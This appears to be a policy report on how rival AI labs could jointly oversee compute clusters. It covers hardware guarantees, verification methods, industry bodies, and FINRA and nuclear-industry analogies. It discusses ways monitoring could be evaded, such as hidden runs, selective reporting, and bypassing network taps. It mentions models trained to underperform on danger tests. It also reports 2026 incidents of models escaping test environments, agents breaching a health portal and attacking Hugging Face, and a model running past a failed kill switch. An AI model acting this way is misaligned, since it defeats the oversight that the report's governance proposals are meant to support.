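- **The guarantee processor** is a small secure computer between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, sign records of what the chip has done and, if its rules say so, block a job.
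- **The enclosure** surrounds the processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. If someone tampers with it, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign believable records. The circuit could also disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

The rules are software, so someone has to be able to change them. Petrie and colleagues consider who that could be, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that every member of a small group of approvers should have to sign any new rules. Each version would expire after, for example, three months, so that no owner could keep using old ones. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one.

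The extension prevents a single approver from threatening to shut down everyone's chips. But if one approver could grant it alone, that approver might secretly keep lenient rules on its own cluster. In the five-key example, the body might require all five signatures to change the rules and three to extend them. The outside-signature rule should then apply to extensions too, or labs A, B and C could keep weak rules in force indefinitely.

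Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks its chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and can't remove them early. Others can confirm that the lock is in place. This would give a joint body a way to keep the owner from breaking its promise, which a contract for irrevocable delegation lacks. Owners could also take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that none had to commit its whole cluster before its rivals had committed anything.

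The rules would stay with the chips when the tenant changed, which would help with rented clusters. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's lease, the same limits would apply to any Grok training run on those machines, at least until the commitment expired.

All of this requires the owners to trust the device. A lab would worry that a rival or a chipmaker had hidden a way to read its data or switch off its chips. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs that anyone can inspect, and laboratory tests of randomly chosen devices. If somebody had compromised 1,000 devices and testers examined one device in every 1,000, the testers would have a 63% chance of examining at least one compromised device. Two groups that distrust each other could also each supply a processor for the device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

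### Checking a cluster without learning its secrets

A joint body also needs to verify that a cluster is doing what its owner says. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that declared jobs are what they appear to be and checking that there are no large undeclared jobs. Several methods could do part of this without showing rivals the code, data or model.

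| Method | What it shows | What the checker learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Approved code ran in a protected part of the chip | The code's hash and the agreed result | Requires R&D for this use (Ansari) |
| Signed workload records | How much computation and which data went into a model | Totals, or only that a total is below a limit | Requires R&D (Ansari) |
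| Partial re-running | Parts of a declared job give the recorded results | Whether they match, if both sides trust the facility | Requires R&D (Ansari); trusted facilities still to be built (Baker and colleagues) |
| Network measurement | Traffic matches the declared jobs | Hashes of the traffic, in the most private design | A detailed design from 2026 |
| Power measurement | Roughly how hard the chips are working | A pattern of use, with clues about the job | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work (Ansari) |

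**Trusted execution environments** are protected areas inside a chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Nvidia's H100 has one. Keys fixed in the chip at manufacture let it sign a statement of what software it is running. Petrie and colleagues cite a working prototype of a test that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the tester.

Such tests are much smaller than a frontier training run. Ansari, relying on the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, wrote that these protections did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested its next generation would add this. Similar protections in ordinary processors have repeatedly had security flaws. For now, a joint body could more safely rely on the AI chip protections to test a finished model than to supervise its training.

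**Signed workload records** show how much computation each device contributed to a model. If three devices each sign for their share, software can add up the figures and report only that the total was below the cap. Through compute accounting, the records can also support a claim that a lab did not carry out a large secret run. If the lab's declared jobs use nearly all of its capacity, too little is left for one.

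In 90 days, lab C has 432 million chip-hours available. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million of these, or 16%. To rule out a hidden run of that size within the quarter, lab C would have to account for at least 84% of its chip-hours. Lab A would have to account for about 94%, because the same run would take a smaller share of its larger cluster. A smaller gap could hide the same run over a longer period. If 5% of lab C's chip-hours were always unexplained, the equivalent of 10,000 chips, they could supply 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days.

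The governance body's calculations are correct only if it knows about every chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer could otherwise report its activities selectively and recommends ways to confirm which chips belong to a cluster.

Network measurement could cover a whole site at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device designed to be installed on every line between a data centre and the outside world. It sends the checker only hashes of the traffic, and the owner keeps the originals. The checker can later pick some of the hashes and have a secure facility compare the matching originals with the declared jobs. Optical splitters let the owner see exactly what the checker receives, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

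Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their method is mainly meant to keep the results of a hidden job from leaving the site, and it wouldn't directly prevent the job from running. Someone would also have to watch the building for connections that bypass the device.

The body could limit network speed as well as measure traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger exchanges needed to train one model across many groups. This would help the body distinguish serving customers from training. It may not work for long, though, because startups have already trained models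 with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents, according to Ansari. Slow links would also do little about automated research, much of which is inference rather than training.

**Partial re-running** tests whether the records are true. The checker picks random pieces of a declared job, and a facility that both sides trust runs them again. If a fraction p of the records is false and the checker tests k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

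- 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record with 96% probability. If one in 100 is false, about 300 checks would be enough for 95%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the method could work for very large clusters.

Re-running can test only jobs that the owner has recorded, so it has to be combined with compute accounting. Repeating an AI job can also give slightly different results, so the checker has to decide how much difference to accept. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool this method as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that all parties trust "a tall order". Labs A, B and C might agree on such a facility more easily than rival states would, since they could share a court system and hire the same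 outside firm to run it.

**Power measurement** is the cheapest place to start, because data centres already meter their electricity. It can show that a supposedly idle cluster is busy, but it is much worse at showing why, since a climate simulation can also use a lot of power for a long time. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would produce false alarms. Researchers are working on finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), for instance, uses readings of the electric current flowing into one Nvidia H200, which is still far short of what supervising a cluster of 200,000 chips would require.

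### Old chips and the owner's premises

The labs' existing chips don't have guarantee processors or tamper-proof enclosures. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If the work began at the end of 2026, the features would become widespread sometime between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That is too late for the slowdown Amodei wants within the next year or two.

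Some controls could be added to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider adding hardware, changing the chips' built-in software, and adapting the network controller that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. An early version might guard a whole server with locks, seals and cameras instead of a special enclosure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could probably design and test one add-on version in less than two years. But in April 2026 Ansari still classed such designs as "requires R&D", so that estimate now looks optimistic.

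Owners also control the buildings, so they can move or disconnect equipment and have far more time alone with it than any inspector. Most researchers therefore assume an opponent as capable as a national government. A joint body of companies could accept weaker protection, because its members have fewer resources and can sue one another. Ansari argues that even for treaties, hardware only needs to reveal tampering, not make it impossible. A seal that lab A's engineers could easily break might still deter lab A if it would lose its deposit for breaking it.

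A joint body could begin with fairly simple tools, such as approval software at each site, power meters, seals and human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. The owners would have to let more outsiders in, which the more advanced methods are mainly meant to avoid. If the controls failed, the body could still ask the site's operator to cut the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort. That only works if the operator obeys or the body has someone on site who can cut the power.

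None of these controls covers chips the body doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site just below that size would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and five such sites working together would take about 58 days. Purchase records would help, since Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

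### Signing without understanding

A signature shows that a key holder approved a particular job, but not that they understood it. Even an accurate description of the job might give little indication of what the finished model will be able to do. Sastry and colleagues note that key holders need enough information to judge the risk, but that some of it may be commercially sensitive. The labs are probably the best judges of one another's plans, but they should also have the least access to them. The government and the technical staff may have to rely on the applicant's explanation, in which case the outside signature could become a formality.

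Better hardware wouldn't reveal what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches for security flaws. The chip performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. For the same reason, a guarantee processor would have difficulty detecting automated research.

Key holders could reduce the risk by approving a run in stages. They might sign for the first 10²⁵ FLOP, then test the partly trained model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to sign for more. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the hardware could stop the run if the developer skipped a test or the model exceeded a danger threshold. But they warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to prevent this.

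## Bodies that AI developers have set up, and what self-regulation has achieved

No AI developer has publicly given a rival or an outside body a key to its cluster. Developers have set up an organisation to exchange information, and two of them have let outside evaluators in. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. American stockbrokers and nuclear utilities have had such bodies for decades, and their experience is probably the best evidence on what the AI versions would need.

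### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members pay for the forum, which publishes guidance on testing and securing advanced models and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities they discovered, though each firm decides what to report.

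The Forum can't inspect or fine anyone, and it has no authority over clusters. But its membership would suit a joint body well, because it includes both developers and the companies that rent machines to them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about 70% of Anthropic's four large compute commitments, and SpaceX accounts for the rest. If Anthropic agreed, the first three could compare what it declared to a joint body with their own billing records, though nothing suggests that they plan to.

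### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money because the tests would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of compute, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay on pacing.

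On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies originally wanted the government to take part. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, which stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. If this account is right, firms that did not want to join also helped deny the body legal backing, much as small oil firms in Texas lobbied against compulsory unitisation.

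李 lists four tasks for SAFA:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

The founders had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of SAFA's working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The founders had also not decided who would be members. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of evaluations, though SAFA might apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how SAFA could apply them to a company that had not joined.

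None of the four tasks concerns clusters. SAFA would set standards for models and auditors, but each member would still decide alone which jobs to run. A joint body would need someone to inspect the machines, and accredited auditors could later do this. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan also leaves out enforcement powers.

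SAFA probably does not exist yet. As of early December 2026, no reliable report or company statement supports one news aggregator's claim that it has launched. In September the founders were still choosing its leaders. ETV Bharat reported that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. 李 reported that they had not yet contacted some of the people on their list.

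### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit outside evaluators. Amodei wanted these evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who work for an agency that can punish the bank, embedded evaluators have only the rights the company has agreed to.

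The most thorough evaluation so far began a month before Amodei's promise. From 12 August to 29 October, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The site uncutnews.ch published a German version of METR's report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, with its own excited commentary, but the text credited to METR is sober. Anthropic gave the evaluators internal figures on its training methods, how much compute went to different areas of training, and the performance it expected from future models. The evaluators also interviewed staff.

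This is closer to what a joint body would need than anything else developers have done voluntarily. Someone who can read internal records and question researchers is much more likely to detect automated research than someone who can only monitor power use and network traffic.

The other labs could not have checked METR's work, however. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers. METR conceded that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Labs A and B would likewise have to trust an evaluator that told them lab C had kept its automated research below an agreed threshold, though this would still be easier than trusting lab C.

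On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see saved copies of partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but may not ask it to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

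thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic, which had offered permanent access like an employee's. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier promise. At least on duration he seems clearly right. If a joint body relied on visits of four months, a lab could wait for the evaluators to leave before it started a forbidden run.

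### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company undertakes to:

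1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking other systems
2. have an internal team check that these controls work
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of all this.

The signatories will also meet to develop common standards, but the accord provides for no common auditor or single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

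The accord opens by stating that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had argued almost exactly this two weeks earlier when he rejected a coordinated slowdown, and he praised the accord as a significant step. He and Amodei could both sign it because it gives no company a say over another. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Their missing signatures matter little for promises about models, but an agreement about clusters would need both companies because they own many of the machines that developers rent.

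Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to the White House statement, as CNA (2026) reported it, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

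On this timetable, companies will hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors are supposed to check are due. The controls are meant to monitor "critical areas", but 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has fully defined these. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, notes that the accord is still non-binding. The dates do make a broken promise easier to notice, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

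| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who pays | What it can do | Penalty for disobeying | Authority over clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers and cloud suppliers | Its members | Share information and publish guidance | None | None |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Write standards, accredit auditors, perhaps test models | Not yet set out | None in the reported plan |
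| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, each with its own evaluators | No common fund | Examine a company from inside and report | An unfavourable report | None, though METR saw figures on Anthropic's training compute |
| White House accord | Six companies | Each company, for its own controls | Commit each company to internal and outside checks | Bad publicity | None |

Companies acting alone have so far done more to hold back AI systems than any of these arrangements. OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, Astra 6.1, in September after the model failed internal safety tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is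 also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

These were real sacrifices. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The delay also counts against the claim that no developer can slow down alone. But each company decided for itself how long to wait, and can decide differently next time.

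### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), SAFA's stated model, regulates US brokerage firms and gets most of its money from fees they pay. Its authority goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed brokers to form associations that police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers registered the main association in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

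Membership was voluntary at first, but the act let members refuse non-members the discounts that brokers gave one another. A non-member then had to buy new securities at the public price and could hardly profit from reselling them. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities with the public.

FINRA can demand a member's records, fine or suspend the firm, expel it, or bar an individual from the industry for life. The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, and hears appeals against penalties. A broker who loses that appeal can go to a federal appeals court. If FINRA fails to do its job, the SEC can remove its directors or cancel its registration.

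| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Maloney Act and later statutes | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Undecided, and probably voluntary |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | No government body |
| Access to records | A member that refuses can lose its right to trade | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, lifetime bars | Not set out |
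| Appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |

Contracts could fill some of these gaps. Labs A, B and C could agree to open their records to SAFA, pay fines from a deposit and take disputes to an arbitrator. But a contract could not give SAFA the equivalent of FINRA's most powerful sanction, expulsion. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop trading with the public, because the law requires membership. A lab expelled from SAFA could go on training models and would no longer have to follow SAFA's rules, so it might prefer to be expelled.

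The original discount rule may be a more realistic model than compulsory membership. SAFA's members might rent capacity to one another on better terms than to outsiders, and Google already has capacity to rent. But antitrust law might forbid this, because AI developers have no equivalent of the Maloney Act, which expressly permitted brokers to discriminate against non-members.

A law that gave SAFA powers like FINRA's would probably also have to put it under a government agency's oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private organisation cannot hold that much power without government review.

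FINRA has missed very large frauds despite its powers. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering the fraud he ran through his investment advisory business, which collapsed in December 2008. They regulated the brokerage but had no general authority over investment advisers. The SEC did have that authority and also missed the fraud, so self-regulation was only part of the problem. SAFA could have a similar gap in its oversight, because a body that tests the models its members plan to release might never see a dangerous model that a member uses only inside its own clusters.

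### Nuclear utilities that inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) resembles a joint body for clusters more closely than FINRA does, because its members each own large, dangerous and expensive machines. US utilities founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Every US utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it, and each keeps its own plants, staff and profits.

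The political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the institute evaluates plants in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). About every two years, a team that includes experts from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches the operators at work, looks at maintenance and training, and discusses its findings with the managers. The institute then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the utilities at a yearly meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who know about it.

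Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident. If the damage exceeds the insurance on the plant where it happened, each owner may have to pay more than $150 million for every reactor it has, however safe its own plants are.

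The institute is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a utility or shut its plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute's peer pressure worked only after the NRC had used that power. For years the institute told the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the plant was badly run, and the company did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the company's recovery plan in a blunt letter to its board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

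US nuclear plants have performed much better since 1979. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Over roughly the same period, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. Rees gives the institute much of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every utility joined the institute, so its members can't be compared with non-members.

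The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. US commercial reactors had run for very roughly 400 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they have run for about 4,500 since, but one accident is too few to estimate the earlier risk reliably. If that risk was one meltdown in 400 reactor-years, the chance of none in the next 4,500 without any improvement would be about 1 in 77,000. If it was one in 4,000, the industry had a 10% chance of an accident by 1979, and then a 32% chance of avoiding another even if nothing improved. The falling number of automatic shutdowns is better evidence, because there were enough shutdowns to show a trend.

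Later research points to other causes as well. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studied plants that utilities sold when some states deregulated electricity. Safety did not get worse after the sales and may have improved, although many people had expected the new owners to cut corners. The institute inspected both the plants that were sold and those that were not, so its inspections can't explain any difference between them. A likely reason safety did not decline is that a reactor earns money only while it is running, and the faults that make it dangerous also tend to stop it.

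The institute has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither the institute nor the NRC had noticed the damage. Peer inspection probably made American reactors safer, but nobody has shown by how much, and it has always worked alongside a regulator.

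### When one member's accident harms all the others

Rees's title refers to the belief among nuclear executives that another accident like Three Mile Island, at any plant, could end the whole industry. Each utility was therefore hostage to the worst one and had a reason to make it improve.

For example, suppose a serious accident at lab C would cost lab C $10 billion, and labs A and B $4 billion each because of stricter laws and lost public trust. A precaution that costs lab C $1 billion would reduce the chance of the accident by 8 percentage points. Lab C's expected saving is 8% of $10 billion, or $0.8 billion, so it won't take the precaution on its own. But labs A and B would each save an expected $0.32 billion, so they have a reason to press lab C, and could even pay the missing $0.2 billion and still save money.

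Now suppose lab C's customers would move to its rivals after an accident, so that labs A and B would each gain $2 billion overall. The precaution would then cost each of them $0.16 billion in expected profit, so they would have no commercial reason to help lab C avoid the accident and some reason to want it to happen.

Nuclear utilities in the 1980s were in the first position. Most had a monopoly in their own area, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a neighbour without losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so an accident that people blamed on a single developer could put the others in the second position. One developer's accident would hurt the others only if governments and customers punished the whole industry.

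The example also includes only the labs' own losses. If an accident did far more damage to everyone else, even three labs that cooperated perfectly would spend too little to prevent it.

Even without this rivalry, shared danger isn't enough to make self-regulation work. In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. American chemical companies responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and no penalties for ignoring the code, so weak performers could join to improve their image. The White House accord carries some of the same risk, since each signatory chooses its own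 auditor and nobody expels a company that does badly.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 had this effect

AI developers had several accidents in 2026 that might have made each company's prospects depend on how safely the others operated. In June, an OpenAI agent got into the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By September, Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In another case, on 20 September, an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

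Some governments have responded by proposing rules for all developers. On 10 November, Australia announced that it would pass binding safety rules for all frontier AI companies operating there, with a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government also published 18 recommendations that day from its review of the Medicare incident. Google and Anthropic may therefore soon have new legal duties partly because of what OpenAI's agent did, as Rees's argument would predict.

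Some AI executives have also begun to talk as nuclear executives did after Three Mile Island. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. According to Fladgate, Musk proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, which resembles the institute's peer inspections. Neither proposal covers rivals' compute clusters. It is also hard to say how much the incidents changed, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had other reasons to want common standards, including fear that AI systems will soon design their successors.

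The AI incidents have frightened many researchers and some governments, but investors have been much less alarmed. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Hugging Face attack, as Amodei acknowledges, hurt nobody and did little economic damage, whereas the Three Mile Island accident left its owner with a ruined reactor and a cleanup that lasted more than a decade. The AI incidents haven't yet made it expensive for a lab to ignore its rivals' failures.

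It may be too early to judge the developers' response. The utilities took about nine months to found their institute, and nine months after the Hugging Face attack would be April 2027. If SAFA opens early that year, the developers will have taken about as long. But SAFA would start without anything like the NRC behind it. The main federal arrangement for examining new models before release is a review that is voluntary for developers, which Trump created by executive order in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Philadelphia Electric ignored its peers for years even though a regulator could close its plant, and a lab that ignored SAFA would have less to fear.

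The developers also have a poor record of telling others about their accidents, a practice the nuclear institute depends on. Australia's prime minister told the public about the Medicare incident in late September, about three months after it happened, and his government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. SAFA's planned rules on reporting incidents could therefore be its most useful early work. Labs might accept them more readily than limits on training, because a report takes little time and the cluster can keep running. But a lab will hesitate to describe a failure candidly if its rivals can use the report to win its customers or learn how its next model works.

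## Trade secrets, competition law and conflicts of interest among rivals

A lab reluctant to tell its rivals about an accident will be even more reluctant to let them oversee its cluster, which holds almost everything they would like to know. Even a willing lab has to consider competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

### What a rival could learn from a cluster

Rivals can learn a lot from the size and date of a training run. Suppose lab C tells the joint body that it will use all 200,000 of its chips for 90 days from 1 March. At 40% utilisation, labs A and B can work out that the run will take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finish at the end of May. They can then guess how capable the new model will be, and rush to release their own or sign customers to long contracts before it comes out. If they also knew how lab C divides its chips between training and serving customers, they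 could estimate how much lab C spends on each answer and how far it could cut its prices.

Methods are probably worth more. They include the code, the choice of training data and the small decisions that make a run efficient. At the 2023 rental price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $390 million. A technique that cut the compute by a fifth would save a rival about $78 million per run. A list of failed experiments would also be useful, because the rival could avoid repeating them.

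A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Clusters that serve customers also hold those customers' questions, documents and code. From this data, a rival could learn who a lab's largest customers are and what they use the model for, and a leak would also expose the customers' own secrets.

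A joint body that only enforces a compute cap doesn't need access to model weights or customer data, because it only has to know how much processing each lab does and when. Limits on automated research are much harder to enforce without exposing a lab's secrets, because asking what its AI systems are working on is close to asking for its methods.

### Safeguards and what they leave exposed

The joint body could employ permanent, neutral staff instead of borrowing experts from its members. Nuclear utilities lend engineers to inspect one another's plants, but an engineer on loan from lab A would return there knowing what she had seen at lab C. Permanent staff avoid that problem, but they might not understand everything they saw, because most people who understand frontier training work for the labs. They would also hold all three labs' secrets in one place, where a single thief could steal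 them.

Separate review teams would reduce that danger. Only the team assigned to lab C would read its plans, and that team would send the board a recommendation without the details. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams" to study each other's confidential figures. But the board's decision can still reveal a secret. If the board refuses a run because the model might be too good at hacking, labs A and B learn what lab C expects the model to do. They would learn that a large run is coming even from an application with no details.

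The joint body's staff may later take jobs at the labs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites under an international treaty, has its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Five years is a long time in AI, but a secrecy agreement is hard to enforce against someone who remembers which ideas work. A ban on joining a lab would protect secrets better, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. The body could instead pay departing staff to take a year off. The labs could also promise not to hire them, but such agreements between employers can break antitrust law unless they are narrow and serve a legitimate joint project.

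Aggregated reporting, in which members see only totals, gives three labs little protection. If the body reports that they used 900 million chip-hours for training last quarter, lab A can subtract its own figure to find the total for B and C. If B then publishes its figure, A can work out C's exactly. In 1996 the US antitrust agencies advised hospitals and doctors on how to exchange price and cost data safely. They said a third party should collect the data, which should be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, none accounting for over 25% of any statistic. The agencies withdrew this advice in 2023, but labs A, B and C would not have met its conditions anyway, because there are only three of them and lab A has half the compute. Data that old would also be useless for stopping a run that could pass the cap within two weeks, so the staff would need daily readings,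 while members would see only totals, months later.

Chemical-weapons inspectors use a method called managed access to enter sites that hold unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present, and let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

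At lab C, inspectors could count racks with the screens off, choose a few to examine, and ask only whether any run had exceeded the cap. Confidential computing might eventually let them get an answer without anyone seeing the underlying records. Limiting access in this way creates a risk for the body as well as the lab, because a rack that lab C refuses to uncover could be the one breaking the rules. Chemists also have a list of substances to test for, but no comparable list of dangerous computations exists. The organisation has carried out thousands of routine inspections, but as far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the hardest version of the method is untested.

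### How US law treats agreements between rivals

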